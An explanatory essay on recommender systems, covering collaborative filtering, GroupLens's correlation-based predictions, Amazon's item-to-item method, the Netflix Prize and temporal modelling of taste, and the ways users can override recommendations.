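# Recommendation systems that infer preferences from user and community behaviour, and why users can override them

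## How a system predicts what someone will like, and what it means to override it

A recommender system is software that ranks items for a person by how well it predicts each will serve a chosen objective, such as an accurate rating, a play or another month's subscription. Streaming services, shops, news sites and social networks use them, mostly because their catalogues are too large for anyone to browse in full. Netflix offered about 7,000 films and series in the United States in October 2025, according to *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues, 2025).

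A viewer opens the Netflix home page and finds rows of titles, with the strongest recommendations at the top left. None of them appeals to her, so she searches for an old thriller that a friend mentioned and watches that instead. The system predicted what she would like, and she overrode its prediction in perhaps a minute. Searching like this is not rare. In *The Netflix Recommender System*, Gomez-Uribe and Hunt (2015), who both worked at Netflix when they wrote it, attributed about 20% of the hours that members streamed to search and the other 80% to recommendations.

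### The table behind the ranking

A recommendation system's data can be laid out as a table with one row for each user and one column for each item. Each cell holds whatever the service knows about that user's response to that item. Nearly all the cells are empty, because each user tries only a small part of the catalogue. The system makes recommendations by guessing what the empty cells would hold. Netflix once released more than 100 million ratings from some 480,000 users on nearly 18,000 films for a public contest, according to Communications of the ACM. The full table would have about 8.6 billion cells, so the ratings filled a little over 1% of it.

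Content filtering predicts what someone will like from descriptions of the items. The internet radio service Pandora, for example, pays trained analysts to score each song on hundreds of musical characteristics, then looks for songs that resemble the ones a listener already likes. Collaborative filtering needs no such descriptions, because it predicts one person's response from the recorded responses of many people. *Matrix Factorization Techniques for Recommender Systems* (Koren, Bell and Volinsky, 2009) gives the example of a user called Joe who likes three films. The system finds other people who liked the same three, all of whom also liked *Saving Private Ryan*, and recommends it to Joe. Collaborative filtering is generally more accurate, but it has no responses to use when an item or a user is new, and content filtering does better in those cases. Services can combine the two, as Netflix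 says it does.

In another example from the same article, *Titanic* has an aggregate rating of 4.2 stars, which is the same for every user. Joe tends to rate films 0.3 stars below the average, so his personalised prediction is 3.9. A more generous user would get a higher one.

The data in the cells matters as much as how the system fills the gaps. Explicit feedback is what a user deliberately states, such as a star rating or a thumbs down. Implicit feedback is what a service infers from behaviour, such as playing a film, finishing it, or leaving it after two minutes. Explicit feedback is cleaner, but giving it takes effort and most people don't bother. Implicit feedback takes no extra effort from users, but it is much harder to interpret.

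Hu, Koren and Volinsky built a television recommender that used only viewing habits, and they describe the difficulties of inferring preferences this way in *Collaborative Filtering for Implicit Feedback Datasets*. A person who never watched a show may dislike it or may never have heard of it. A viewer may be asleep while the television is on. More viewing also does not necessarily mean a stronger liking, since someone may watch her favourite film once and a merely pleasant series every week.

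Their remedy was to split each observation into a preference and a confidence. Let r be the number of times a user watched a show in full, so that 0.7 means she saw 70% of it. The system records a preference of 1 if r is above zero and 0 otherwise. It also records a confidence, c = 1 + αr, and setting α to 40 gave good results. A show she never watched counts as "no preference" with a confidence of 1. A show she watched 70% of counts as "likes" with a confidence of 29, and one she watched twice has a confidence of 81. When the system fits its model, it gives more weight to errors where the confidence is higher, so a mistake about a show she watches often matters more than a mistake about one she has never watched.

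The simple version of this rule counts ten minutes of a show as a weak liking, even if the viewer abandoned it in disgust. (Hu and colleagues mention a minimum threshold as one possible variation.) The simple version also treats a series that she finished but wished she hadn't started the same as one she loved.

### Five ways to override

A user overrides a recommendation system by choosing against its ranking, correcting it, switching it off or leaving. The five main kinds of override are listed here from the least to the most demanding for the user.

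1. Choose another item. The viewer skips the top row and plays something from the eighth. This takes seconds, but she can only pick from what the page displays.
2. Search. She names what she wants, which requires that she already know. Search is also less of an escape than it looks. Netflix includes its prediction of what a member would enjoy among the factors that order the results, and Gomez-Uribe and Hunt show a search for a film missing from the catalogue that returned recommendations in its place.
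3. Correct the system. She gives a thumbs down, or presses a "not interested" button if there is one. She spends effort now for better rankings later, and the bargain is only good if the button does something.
4. Switch personalisation off. She loses the good predictions along with the bad ones, and not every service offers the switch.
5. Leave. She cancels the subscription or deletes the account, and gives up the catalogue, and on a social network her contacts too.

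A user can search or choose another item to change what she watches tonight, or correct the system to change what it shows her next week. These overlap on a service that learns from behaviour, because watching a thriller she searched for also gives the system evidence of what she likes. Watching a title the system ranked highly does the same. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt describe a "strong positive feedback loop" at Netflix, in which titles that members engage with get recommended to more members, who then engage with them. Most of the company's statistical models at the time did not account for this loop.

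Users may also misjudge whether a correction has worked. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) defines control as a user's ability to choose what she sees and whether and how far it is personalised, and to understand the processes behind it. The paper points out that users can feel in control when they aren't, and vice versa. A placebo control, which does nothing, may leave users more satisfied, while they may fail to notice a real control with large effects. Testing an override therefore requires measuring how the rankings change after someone uses it, because neither the presence of a button nor users' satisfaction with it is good evidence that it works.

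### When a recommender works against its user

Complaints about recommenders tend to confuse three faults that have different remedies: a wrong prediction, an objective that differs from the user's, and an action the user cannot refuse.

Wrong predictions are an everyday problem. If a small child watches the same cartoon thirty times on a parent's profile, the parent's home page will show cartoons. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt list this among their unsolved problems. The mistake is irritating, but the parent can scroll past it, and nobody benefits from it, including the company.

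A service's objectives can conflict with a user's even when its predictions are perfect. A service that maximises hours watched might correctly predict that a viewer who means to go to bed will stay up for three more episodes of a series, and recommend it even though she will be tired the next day. *The Fault in Our Recommendations* (2024), a theoretical paper, finds that the policy that maximises engagement, meaning measured use such as clicks and hours, can differ starkly from the one that maximises users' utility, largely because the engagement-maximising policy explores too little of what users might like. The loss to users can be substantial however far ahead the platform looks. The paper also finds that more varied recommendations would recover much of this loss with little loss of engagement, so at least in that model, a good part of the conflict is avoidable.

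A system can deny a user the chance to refuse an action even when it makes no error and does nothing she would object to. A mail filter that silently deletes scam messages gives its user no say over any of them, and she is probably glad of it. But if the filter errs or has a bad objective, she can't catch the problem.

A system acts against a user's interests when it pursues an objective that conflicts with the user's good, by means the user cannot easily notice, refuse or undo. A wrong prediction alone does not meet this definition, nor does a self-serving ranking that the user can recognise and scroll past. Ease is a matter of degree, and a setting four menus down technically lets a user refuse but makes refusing difficult. An agent, which is a system that chooses and carries out actions for someone (its principal), meets the definition more readily than a ranked list does, because it can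 act before the principal has seen the options.

### Interests and momentary preferences

The definition depends on "the user's good", and what people do is an unreliable guide to that. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) describes a party host who sees that a guest has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips and refills it. The guest may love chips, or may have been hoping the host would take the bowl away. In the second case, the host has made things worse despite being kind and observant.

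Their model gives the user an impulsive side and a forward-looking side. After each item in a stream of posts or videos, the impulsive side moves on to the next one with probability p. Otherwise, the forward-looking side decides whether to stay. After each item there is also a probability 1 − q that the forward-looking side has had enough, after which further items are worth nothing to it but still take time.

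As a made-up example, let q be 0.9, so that the user gets something out of ten items on average, and let each of those be worth two units and take one unit of time. If p is 0.5, she drifts through p/(1 − p) = 1 further item before she stops, for a total of eleven items and a net benefit of 9. If the platform then finds more gripping content and p rises to 0.9, she drifts through nine further items, for a total of nineteen, and her net benefit falls to 1. At 0.95 she drifts through nineteen further items and her net benefit is −9, so a user who foresees this stops visiting. A platform that tracks session length would see engagement rise and then collapse.

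Kleinberg and colleagues assume a platform whose only aim is to make its users happy, so the harm comes entirely from treating behaviour as preference. They add that longer sessions do mean happier users for some content, which they compare to salad rather than chips, but the two kinds of content can look the same in the data.

*Large Language Models, and LLM-Based Agents, Should Be Used to Enhance the Digital Public Sphere* (2024) contrasts revealed preferences, which are what people choose among the options they happen to notice, with considered preferences, which are what they would choose with adequate information, a richer set of options and enough self-control. A stated preference is what someone says they want when asked. It may be closer to their considered preference, or it may just be what sounds respectable. People also have preferences about their preferences. For example, someone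 might enjoy a film and wish they didn't, which Ashton and Franklin (2022) call a guilty pleasure.

Considered preferences are a reasonable working stand-in for interests, but they leave some cases unresolved. Stray and colleagues raise the case of a user who asks for dieting videos but seems to have an eating disorder. If research indicates that such videos lead to bad outcomes for people like her, should the system refuse her explicit request? Khosrowi and Beck (2026), in *Like It or Not*, go further and argue that research on recommenders has no coherent account of how preference, choice and welfare relate, so the usual justification (the system estimates your preferences and finds you good items) has little support. If they are right, it is harder to show either that a recommender serves its users or that it wrongs them.

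### Tool or optimiser

The first of two natural views is that a recommender is a tool and its output is advice, which users can ignore, as the viewer with her thriller did. There is also a formal argument for leaving the final decision to the user, which matters most for software that acts on its own. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt add a commercial reason to trust the recommender. They thought that maximising revenue was "fairly equivalent" to maximising the value members got, because Netflix's revenue then came only from subscriptions, which members could cancel very easily. Personalisation can also do measurable good. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) reports a large field experiment by Donnelly and colleagues in which consumers gained substantially more from personalised rankings than from a bestseller list, although some gained much more than others.

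On the second view, a recommender optimises for an objective its owner picks. Stray and colleagues note that every recommender has to be useful to its operator by some measure, even if the measure isn't profit. Netflix's engineers kept the variants of their algorithms that improved retention and medium-term engagement. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt wrote that customers ask for plenty of choice and good search, which is very different from "what actually works", a few compelling choices simply presented. A ranking also steers people without forbidding anything. *Digital Nudging with Recommender Systems* (2020) treats recommendations as nudges, in part because they change how easy an item is to choose. In 2015 the typical Netflix member lost interest after 60 to 90 seconds, having looked at 10 to 20 titles, which is at most one in 350 of the titles in today's catalogue.

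Zielnicki and colleagues estimated, from the viewing of two million American members, that replacing Netflix's current system with a popularity list would cut engagement by 12%, and that random recommendations would cut it by 16%. Showing a title to an average member triples the chance that she watches it. But when they compared members whom the system had picked out for a title with average members who did not see it recommended, exposure alone explained only 6.8% of the gap in viewing. Prior taste explained 51.3%, and the remaining 41.9% came from recommending the title to people on whom a recommendation has more effect than usual. The system therefore seems to work more by matching titles to members than by pushing titles on them. However, the study measured viewing, the researchers were employed or paid by Netflix, and they decline to make precise claims about the value to users.

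The argument from easy cancellation is weaker than it seems. A subscriber stays as long as the service is worth more to her than it costs, so her staying shows that her net benefit is positive but gives little evidence of its size. The user in the worked example comes back when her net benefit is 1, just as she did when it was 9.

Neither view is right about recommenders in general, because the answer depends on how a particular system works. The main differences are whether it infers preferences from what users deliberately say, what they do, or both, and what it maximises and who chose that goal. Systems also differ in how users can override them, how much effort that takes, and how it affects the rankings users see afterwards.

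## How GroupLens predicted a reader's rating from other readers' ratings

Usenet was a worldwide collection of discussion boards, called newsgroups, that people used through programs called news clients. By 1994 it had more than 8,000 newsgroups and carried over 100 megabytes of messages a day, and almost everyone complained that too few messages were worth reading. *GroupLens* (Resnick, Iacovou and colleagues, 1994) described a system that put a predicted rating next to each message to help readers decide what to open. The system was one of the first to make such predictions automatically, and its method is simple enough to work through by hand.

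### Tapestry's handwritten filters

The term "collaborative filtering" comes from Tapestry, an experimental mail system at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center that was slightly older than GroupLens. *Using Collaborative Filtering to Weave an Information Tapestry* (1992), by Goldberg, Nichols and colleagues, describes the system. Users could attach notes to documents, such as endorsements, and write filters that drew on other people's notes and replies. For example, a user with no time to read a busy newsgroup for Unix experts might know that Smith, Jones and O'Brien read everything there and replied only to the interesting messages. She could then ask for every document that any of the three had replied to. Each message she received was labelled with the filter that had selected it, so she knew which filter to fix when junk arrived.

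This gave her complete control over whose judgement she relied on, but she had to know whom to trust. *Collaborative Filtering Recommender Systems* (Schafer, Frankowski and colleagues, 2007) points out that this limits such a system to communities whose members know each other. GroupLens compared ratings to find suitable people automatically, so its readers didn't need to know who those people were, but they also no longer chose them.

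### The calculation

After reading a Usenet article, a GroupLens user typed a rating from 1 (worst) to 5 (best). Servers collected the ratings and kept a separate table for each newsgroup, because two people who agree about programming may not agree about jokes. The servers then predicted ratings on the assumption that people who agreed in the past will probably agree again.

In a made-up example with films instead of articles, Ana has not seen film D, and the system has to predict how she would rate it.

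| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 5 | 3 | 4 | ? |
| Ben | 4 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Cam | 1 | 5 | 3 | 3 |

The system first finds people who have rated D and some of the same films as Ana. Ben and Cam have both rated D, and each shares three other films with her: A, B and C. The system calculates each person's mean rating for those three films, which is 4 for Ana and 3 for Ben and Cam, and subtracts it from their ratings. Ana and Ben both have deviations of +1, −1 and 0 for A, B and C, while Cam's are −2, +2 and 0.

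Next, it gives Ben and Cam each a weight, which is the Pearson correlation between that person's ratings and Ana's. If x is Ana's deviation for a shared film and y is the other person's, the weight is

w = Σxy / √(Σx² × Σy²)

For Ben this is 2/√(2 × 2) = +1, which is perfect agreement. For Cam it is −4/√(2 × 8) = −1, which is perfect disagreement.

Finally, the system starts from Ana's own mean and adds the weighted average of how far the others' ratings of D depart from their means. If d is that departure, then

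prediction = Ana's mean + Σ(w × d) / Σ|w|

Ben gave D a 4, one above his mean, and Cam gave it a 3, exactly his mean. The prediction is 4 + (1 × 1 + (−1) × 0)/2 = 4.5. The plain average of the two ratings is 3.5.

The denominator sums the absolute values of the weights, since weights of +1 and −1 would otherwise cancel and leave a division by zero. *Recommender Systems*, by Melville and Sindhwani, gives the formula with signed weights, which is safe only when all the people the system has selected agree with the user.

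### Why Cam is worth listening to

Cam hated Ana's favourite film and loved the one she liked least. He disagrees with her so regularly that his ratings are as informative as those of someone who agrees with her, once the system reverses the sign. If he had given D a 2 instead of a 3, the plain average would have fallen to 3, while the prediction for Ana would have risen to 5. Resnick and colleagues give the example of a reader who misunderstands the scale and thinks 1 is the best score. If his tastes otherwise match another reader's perfectly, his 1 produces a prediction of 5 for that reader. Someone whose ratings bear no relation to Ana's reveals nothing about hers, so his weight is zero.

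Lee and Moore (1995), in *Learning Automated Product Recommendations Without Observable Features*, tested a version of the method that ignores anyone whose correlation with the user is negative, as Cam's is. In the example, this would leave only Ben, and the prediction would be 5.

Lee and Moore also point out that correlation shows whether two people's ratings move together, but not how much one person's ratings change when the other's do. Cam's ratings vary twice as much as Ana's. If he gave D a 1, the formula would predict 5.5 for Ana, which is off the scale. Another of their methods fits a line between each pair of users, so that a two-point rise in Cam's rating predicts a one-point drop in Ana's. His 1 would then imply a 5 from her, as Ben's 4 does.

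### Personal predictions against plain averages

*GroupLens* (Konstan, Miller and colleagues, 1997) reported on a seven-week public trial in 1996. The 250 volunteers submitted 47,569 ratings and received more than 600,000 predictions. The table shows how closely two kinds of prediction correlated with readers' actual ratings, where 1 would be a perfect correlation.

| Newsgroup | Average of all users | Personalised prediction |
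|---|---|---|
| Jokes | 0.49 | 0.62 |
| Recipes | 0.05 | 0.33 |
| Linux system development | 0.41 | 0.55 |

Personalisation helped in all three groups, but the size of the benefit depended on how much people's tastes differed. In the jokes group, readers largely agreed, mainly because many of the messages weren't meant to be funny. In the recipes group, a vegetarian and a meat-eater might share a love of chocolate desserts and nothing else, so the average rating was nearly useless as a prediction. Personalised predictions for recipes still had a correlation of only 0.33 with readers' actual ratings, which accounts for about 11% of the variation. On other data, Lee and Moore found a significant improvement over recommending the most popular product in some domains but not in others.

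Readers might have shifted their ratings towards the predictions they saw, which would make the predictions look more accurate in these figures than they really were. Konstan and colleagues repeated the analysis for users who had not seen a prediction before rating and found the same results. Later experiments tested for this effect more directly by showing people false predictions.

### Amazon's item-to-item version

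GroupLens compared each user with other users. Deshpande and Karypis note in *Item-Based Top-N Recommendation Algorithms* that the computation this requires grows in proportion to the number of customers. That was manageable with 250 volunteers, but by 2003 Amazon had more than 29 million customers and several million products, and an online shop has perhaps half a second to produce its recommendations.

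Linden, Smith and York's *Amazon.com Recommendations* described a solution that year, which was to look for similar items instead of similar people. Amazon prepares a table of similar items in advance. For each item, the program finds what else its buyers bought and calculates a similarity for each pair. A common measure is the cosine, which for purchases is the number of people who bought both items divided by the square root of the product of the numbers who bought each. If 100 people bought a certain tent, 400 bought a certain torch and 50 bought both, the similarity is 50/√(100 × 400) = 0.25. The division prevents a bestseller from looking similar to everything just because so many people own it.

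When a customer visits, the system looks up the items most similar to those she has bought or rated, combines the lists, and recommends the most popular or most closely correlated items. The time this takes depends on how many items she has bought or rated, not on how many customers or products Amazon has. Building the table of similar items is still very slow, but customers don't have to wait for it. Linden and colleagues say the method gives excellent recommendations from as few as two or three items, but they are describing their own company's product, and their article includes no accuracy figures. Melville and Sindhwani also say the approach often improves recommendations.

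Amazon also had a different objective from GroupLens, which tried to predict ratings. Linden and colleagues call Amazon's recommendations a "targeted marketing tool" and cite click and purchase rates. According to Schafer and colleagues, Amazon's algorithm never calculated a predicted rating, and the site displayed the average customer rating instead. A GroupLens user who saw a predicted rating of 5 beside an article she found dull knew that the system had misjudged her. An Amazon customer had no predicted rating to check, but she could see why the site had recommended each item, and could rate both the recommended products and her past purchases.

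### Where the method fails

The most basic problem is that most of the table is empty. At ten seconds per article, a person can read 360 articles in an hour, but Usenet in the mid-1990s received at least 50,000 new messages a day. Participants in the 1996 trial rated as few as 1% to 2% of the articles in busy newsgroups, so any two of them might have rated very few of the same articles. If two people share only two ratings, their correlation is always +1 or −1, however similar their tastes are, unless one of them gave both items the same score. GroupLens therefore gave less weight to correlations based on few shared ratings. Matrix factorisation, which describes users and items by a small number of hidden features, later offered another way to fill in sparse tables.

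New items and new users are the extreme cases. GroupLens could predict nothing about an article until someone had rated it, and most sites deleted articles after about a week. Readers also had a reason to wait for others to rate articles first, since those ratings could help them avoid bad articles. New users had to rate several articles before they received any predictions, and many gave up before then. More than half of the people who signed up for the trial stopped rating actively after a couple of weeks, although many participants were still using the system six months after the trial ended.

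Konstan and colleagues were experimenting with three remedies. They could show newcomers the overall average until they had rated enough articles. They could treat the time someone spent reading an article as a rating, which their early studies found to be nearly as accurate as asking for one. They could also add "filter-bots", programs that rate every article by a simple rule, such as its length, and appear in the table like ordinary users. If a reader likes short articles, her ratings will correlate with those of a bot that rates short articles highly, and the bot's ratings will then help predict hers for articles no human has read.

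People with unusual taste are harder to help, because rating more articles won't find them a match if nobody resembles them. (Someone whose taste is the exact opposite of Ana's doesn't have this problem, since her ratings still help predict his.) The predicted score also doesn't show how weak the matches are. The formula divides by the total of the weights, so only their relative sizes matter. If the only person who has rated an article has a correlation of just 0.05 with the reader, his opinion counts in full, and the resulting score looks as trustworthy as any other.

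Finally, people can open accounts just to promote or discredit an item with false ratings. Resnick and colleagues argue that users have an incentive to rate honestly because false ratings would spoil their own predictions, but someone who doesn't want predictions has no such incentive. An account that rates only film D shares no films with Ana, so it doesn't affect her prediction. But an account that copies her ratings of A, B and C and then gives D a 1 gets a weight of +1 and cuts her prediction from 4.5 to 3.3. Copying would have been easy in the 1994 design, which posted everyone's ratings to a public newsgroup under pseudonyms, and one person could presumably have used several pseudonyms. In 2009, Michel Wedel, a professor of consumer science, suggested to Communications of the ACM that the best recommenders were moving away from explicit ratings partly because people could skew them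 on purpose.

### What the reader could still do

Most of these failures did little harm to a GroupLens reader. Konstan and colleagues found that users wanted to read only 5% to 30% of the articles in a typical newsgroup, and they could dismiss an unwanted one in a few seconds. If they missed a valuable article, it often resurfaced in the replies. Konstan and colleagues contrast this with legal research, where missing an important precedent can do far more harm than reading irrelevant cases.

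The design also let readers decide what to read. Konstan and colleagues wanted to "provide advice rather than exercise censorship", so GroupLens supplied scores for the articles instead of just shortening the list. One modified news client kept articles in their usual order and added a column of scores, while another moved discussions with high scores to the top. Resnick and colleagues allowed for clients that would hide low-scoring articles, so a reader's freedom depended partly on her client. But the system was open, and anyone could write a different client or rating server. The articles came from the ordinary Usenet servers, so readers who stopped using GroupLens could still get them, without the scores.

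Ana's own ratings correct the system. Suppose she watches D, dislikes it and gives it a 2. Over the four films they now share, Ben's weight falls from 1 to 0.13, and Cam's shrinks from −1 to −0.63. Ben, previously her perfect match, now has much less influence than Cam. If they had hundreds of films in common, one more rating would change the weights much less. In the 1996 trial, the server updated each pair's correlation about once a day.

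This kind of correction works much better for scores that are too high than for scores that are too low. If the first few readers overrate an article, others open it and mark it down. But if the first few underrate it, the people who would have liked it may never open it, so the low score remains. Resnick and colleagues suggested it might be necessary to reward some people, with money, fame or access to predictions, for reading articles that everyone else was skipping.

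## The Netflix Prize and the modelling of taste over time

In October 2006 Netflix, which then rented out DVDs by post, launched the Netflix Prize, offering a million dollars to anyone who could predict its customers' ratings 10% more accurately than its own system, Cinematch. Contestants received the 100 million dated ratings described earlier, which customers had given between 1998 and 2005. More than 4,000 teams had entered by the summer of 2009, according to Communications of the ACM. Their work made matrix factorisation a standard method and showed how much a person's ratings change over time.

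### How Netflix scored the predictions

The official rules, which Netflix (2006) published at the start, describe a further 2.8 million ratings, drawn from customers' most recent ones. Contestants saw the customer, film and date for each, but not the star rating. They submitted predictions of the missing ratings, and Netflix calculated the root mean squared error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared error.

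Suppose a system misses four ratings by 1, 0, 0 and 2 stars. The squared errors are 1, 0, 0 and 4, their average is 1.25, and the RMSE is √1.25, or about 1.12. A system that missed all four by 0.75 stars would have the same average error but an RMSE of only 0.75, because squaring gives large errors more weight.

Netflix divided the withheld ratings at random into a quiz set and a test set. It published each team's score on the quiz set but used the test set to decide the prize. Yehuda Koren, a member of the winning team, explained that this prevented teams from gaming the contest by learning about the quiz set through repeated submissions.

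Predicting each film's average rating for every user would give a score of 1.0540 on the quiz set, according to *Statistical Significance of the Netflix Challenge* (2012). Cinematch scored 0.9514, about 10% better. On the test set it scored 0.9525, so a winner needed 0.8572 or less.

Progress was quick at first. Koren's team beat Cinematch by 8.43% in 2007, winning the first annual progress prize, and by 9.46% in 2008, after joining with another team. It did not pass 10% until the summer of 2009, after a further merger. Passing that mark started a 30-day final round, in which a rival coalition, The Ensemble, caught up. Both scored 0.8567 on the test set, and Koren's coalition, BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos, won because it had submitted about 20 minutes earlier. Its score on the quiz set was 0.8554.

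### Matrix factorisation

A neighbourhood method such as GroupLens compares people's ratings directly. Matrix factorisation instead gives each user and each film a short list of numbers, or vector, and learns these numbers from the ratings. The prediction is

overall mean + user bias + item bias + (user vector · item vector)

A bias here is a tendency to give or receive ratings above or below the average, like Joe's habit of rating films 0.3 stars low. The dot means multiplying the matching numbers in the two vectors and adding the results.

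Suppose the overall mean is 3.6 and a user, Nora, is considering a film. The film's bias is 0.4 and hers is −0.3, so the predicted rating from the mean and biases alone is 3.7. Her vector is (1.0, −0.5) and the film's is (0.6, 0.2). Their dot product is 1.0 × 0.6 + (−0.5) × 0.2 = 0.5, which raises the prediction to 4.2. The film has plenty of the first feature, which Nora likes, and a little of the second, which she dislikes.

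Nobody labels these features in advance. Koren and colleagues looked at the two most important ones in the Netflix data and found that they made sense to anyone who knew the films. The first ran from lowbrow comedies and horror films to more serious films with strong female leads. The second ran from quirky independent films to formulaic mainstream ones. *The Wizard of Oz* was in the middle of both. *Annie Hall* and *Citizen Kane* were, surprisingly, next to each other. Both are acclaimed classics by famous directors, and a third feature separated them. Some features have no obvious interpretation.

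With 100 features, the vectors for every user and film contain about 50 million numbers, while the full table has more than 8.5 billion cells. One person's ratings can now help predict another's even if the two have rated none of the same films, because other users' ratings connect the films each has seen.

### One step of learning

A common way to learn the numbers is stochastic gradient descent, which Simon Funk popularised for this purpose in a blog post during the contest's first months. The system goes through the known ratings one at a time, predicts each, and adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the error.

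Nora watches the film and gives it a 3. The error is 3 − 4.2 = −1.2. If the step size is 0.1, the system changes both biases by 0.1 × −1.2 = −0.12. It changes Nora's vector by −0.12 times the film's vector, and the film's vector by −0.12 times Nora's old vector.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Nora's bias | −0.30 | −0.42 |
| Film's bias | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| Nora's vector | (1.0, −0.5) | (0.928, −0.524) |
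| Film's vector | (0.6, 0.2) | (0.48, 0.26) |
| Prediction | 4.20 | 3.77 |

Nora's low rating raises the film's second number. She dislikes whatever that number measures, so her rating is evidence that the film has more of it than the model had estimated. The film's numbers are used in everyone's predictions, so her rating affects other users too. For a user with the vector (−0.5, 1.5), whose tastes are roughly the opposite of hers, the predicted rating rises by 0.03.

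Real systems take much smaller steps. Koren (2009), in *Collaborative Filtering with Temporal Dynamics*, used a step size of 0.005 for one model and went through the data 25 times. Each step also pulls every number slightly towards zero, which the example leaves out. Without that pull, a system that stores 100 numbers for someone who has rated three films could match those ratings perfectly and still predict her fourth badly.

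### Information in the choice of what to rate

People mostly watch films they expect to like and then rate some of them, so the films they rate aren't a random sample. Koren and Bell point out in *Advances in Collaborative Filtering* that the list of titles someone has rated therefore reveals something about her preferences, whatever scores she gave. A person who gave four war films two stars each probably still has different tastes from someone who has never rented one.

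Koren's model uses this by giving each film a second vector. It adds up the second vectors of all the films a user has rated, divides by the square root of the number of films, and adds the result to the user's own vector. Suppose Nora has rated four war films, each with a second vector of (0.1, 0). They add up to (0.4, 0), and dividing by √4 gives (0.2, 0). Her vector goes from (1.0, −0.5) to (1.2, −0.5), and the original prediction of 4.2 becomes 4.32. The stars she gave the war films do not affect this adjustment. Her choice of which films to rate is a form of implicit feedback, and it was available even in a dataset of only explicit ratings.

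### Why a rating depends on the day

The model so far treats Nora as the same person in 2001 and 2005. Koren lists several reasons this is wrong. Her tastes may change, so that a fan of psychological thrillers becomes a fan of crime dramas a year later. She may start using the scale differently and give three stars to films she would once have given four. People also judge a film relative to others they have rated recently. And some of the ratings may not be Nora's, since households often share an account.

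Koren found that the ratings a customer gives on a single day tend to cluster around one value. This could come from her mood, from the influence of one rating on the next, or from a different member of the family doing the rating. He therefore divided her bias into a fixed part, a gradual drift, and a separate adjustment for each day on which she rated something:

bias on day t = fixed bias + α × (distance from her average rating date)^0.4 + adjustment for day t

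The drift is negative for dates before the average. The power of 0.4 makes it slow down, so the drift 400 days from the average date is only 1.7 times the drift at 100 days. If Nora's α is 0.02, then 100 days after her average date her drift is about 0.13. If she is also in a generous mood that adds half a star, her bias that day is −0.3 + 0.13 + 0.5 = 0.33, and the prediction for the same film is about 4.8 instead of 4.2.

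The user's vector changes in the same way, with a drift and a daily adjustment for each feature. The film's vector stays fixed, and its bias changes only about every ten weeks, because a film's popularity changes slowly.

The table shows the result of each addition on the quiz set. Except for Cinematch, the rows from fixed biases to drifting tastes are Koren's results. The matrix factorisation models among them use 200 features.

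| Predictor | RMSE |
|---|---|
| Each film's average | 1.0540 |
| Fixed biases only | 0.9799 |
| Film biases that drift | 0.9771 |
| User biases that drift as well | 0.9731 |
| Daily adjustments to user biases as well | 0.9605 |
| Cinematch | 0.9514 |
| Matrix factorisation with fixed biases | 0.9009 |
| The same, plus which titles the user rated | 0.8911 |
| The same, plus drifting biases and tastes | 0.8799 |
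| Winning ensemble | 0.8554 |

Among the models that use only biases, the daily adjustments account for about two-thirds of the gain from modelling time. In the full model, modelling drift reduced the error by a little over 1%, which was more than the gain from using the list of rated titles. A 10-feature model that included drift was more accurate than a 200-feature model that did not. Charles Elkan, a judge of the contest, told Communications of the ACM that Koren's paper was the first to do a good job of modelling these effects mathematically.

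Daily adjustments improve predictions by accounting for temporary shifts in past ratings. They cannot anticipate Nora's mood next Tuesday, and Koren's 2010 version of *Collaborative Filtering with Temporal Dynamics* explains that the model sets the adjustment to zero for any new day. If Nora rated ten comedies on one cheerful evening and gave them all an extra star, a model without daily adjustments would infer that she loves comedies. A model with them can attribute the extra stars to that evening.

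Koren also tried a simpler way to handle changing tastes, which was to give old ratings less weight. He tested various rates of discounting, and predictions were best with none. Many old preferences persist, and even a rating that no longer reflects Nora's taste helps to establish which films tend to appeal to the same people.

In early 2004, the average rating in the data suddenly jumped from about 3.4 stars to more than 3.6. People who had joined earlier also started giving higher ratings, so the arrival of less demanding customers does not explain the jump. Koren separated the predictions into the part due to biases and the part due to the match between users and films. The match improved steadily from 2004 onwards, which suggests that Netflix was getting better at finding films that suited people. The biases also jumped once, and Koren's guesses at the cause included a change in the labels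 beside the stars, for example from "superb" to "loved it", which would make five stars easier to give.

Koren's method measures changes in taste but does not identify their causes. He cites a report that Cinematch's suggestions drove 60% of Netflix's rentals, so some of the drift could have been preference shift, meaning change caused by the recommendations. A model fitted to past ratings would treat such a change the same way as a taste Nora had developed on her own.

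### Why Netflix did not use the full winning entry

Koren's best single model in the table was about 7.5% better than Cinematch. The winners reached 10% by combining the predictions of many models. Koren and colleagues had already used more than 100 sets of predictions in their prize-winning entries before the final round.

Netflix never put the full ensemble into service. The company said in an April 2012 blog post that it had tested some of the new methods, but the extra accuracy did not seem to justify the engineering work. It had already adopted two methods from the 2007 progress prize, including matrix factorisation, after adapting them to handle more than 5 billion ratings instead of 100 million. Netflix was still using algorithms from the contest to predict ratings in 2015.

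Netflix's business had also changed from posting DVDs to streaming. With DVDs, a rating was its main evidence that a customer had watched a film. Streaming let it record what people played and when they stopped. *Netflix goes 'beyond five stars' in a more detailed explanation of recommendations* (Lawler, 2012) covered the second part of the blog post, in which Netflix described trying to predict what members would both play and enjoy. Adding predicted ratings and other improvements made its rankings more than 200% better than a popularity baseline, by the company's own measure. More recently, Zielnicki and colleagues estimated that going back to matrix factorisation would reduce engagement by 4%.

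### Identifying people in the released data

Before releasing the data, Netflix replaced customers' identities with random numbers and altered some customers' records by deleting ratings, inserting false ones and changing dates. Narayanan and Shmatikov (2008), in *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets*, showed that customers could still be identified.

The attacker knows a few films that someone has rated, and roughly when. A colleague might mention them over lunch, for example. A program scores every record in the data by how well it matches this information, then checks whether the scores show a convincing match. Two to eight ratings were typically enough, even if the dates were off by two weeks and some of the ratings were completely wrong.

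This works because most of the table is empty. Nobody else has rated quite the same films as Nora at the same times, and for the vast majority of customers, no other record in the data was similar. Adding noise doesn't help much, because Netflix needed the ratings to remain useful for prediction. According to the contest rules, Netflix's alterations made no significant difference to Cinematch's accuracy. Narayanan and Shmatikov argue that their method tolerates errors small enough to leave a dataset useful.

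They then matched public ratings on the Internet Movie Database with the Netflix records of known users. This revealed those users' other ratings, from which they inferred apparent political preferences and other potentially sensitive information. A person may be happy to review a few films under her own name but want to keep her other ratings private.

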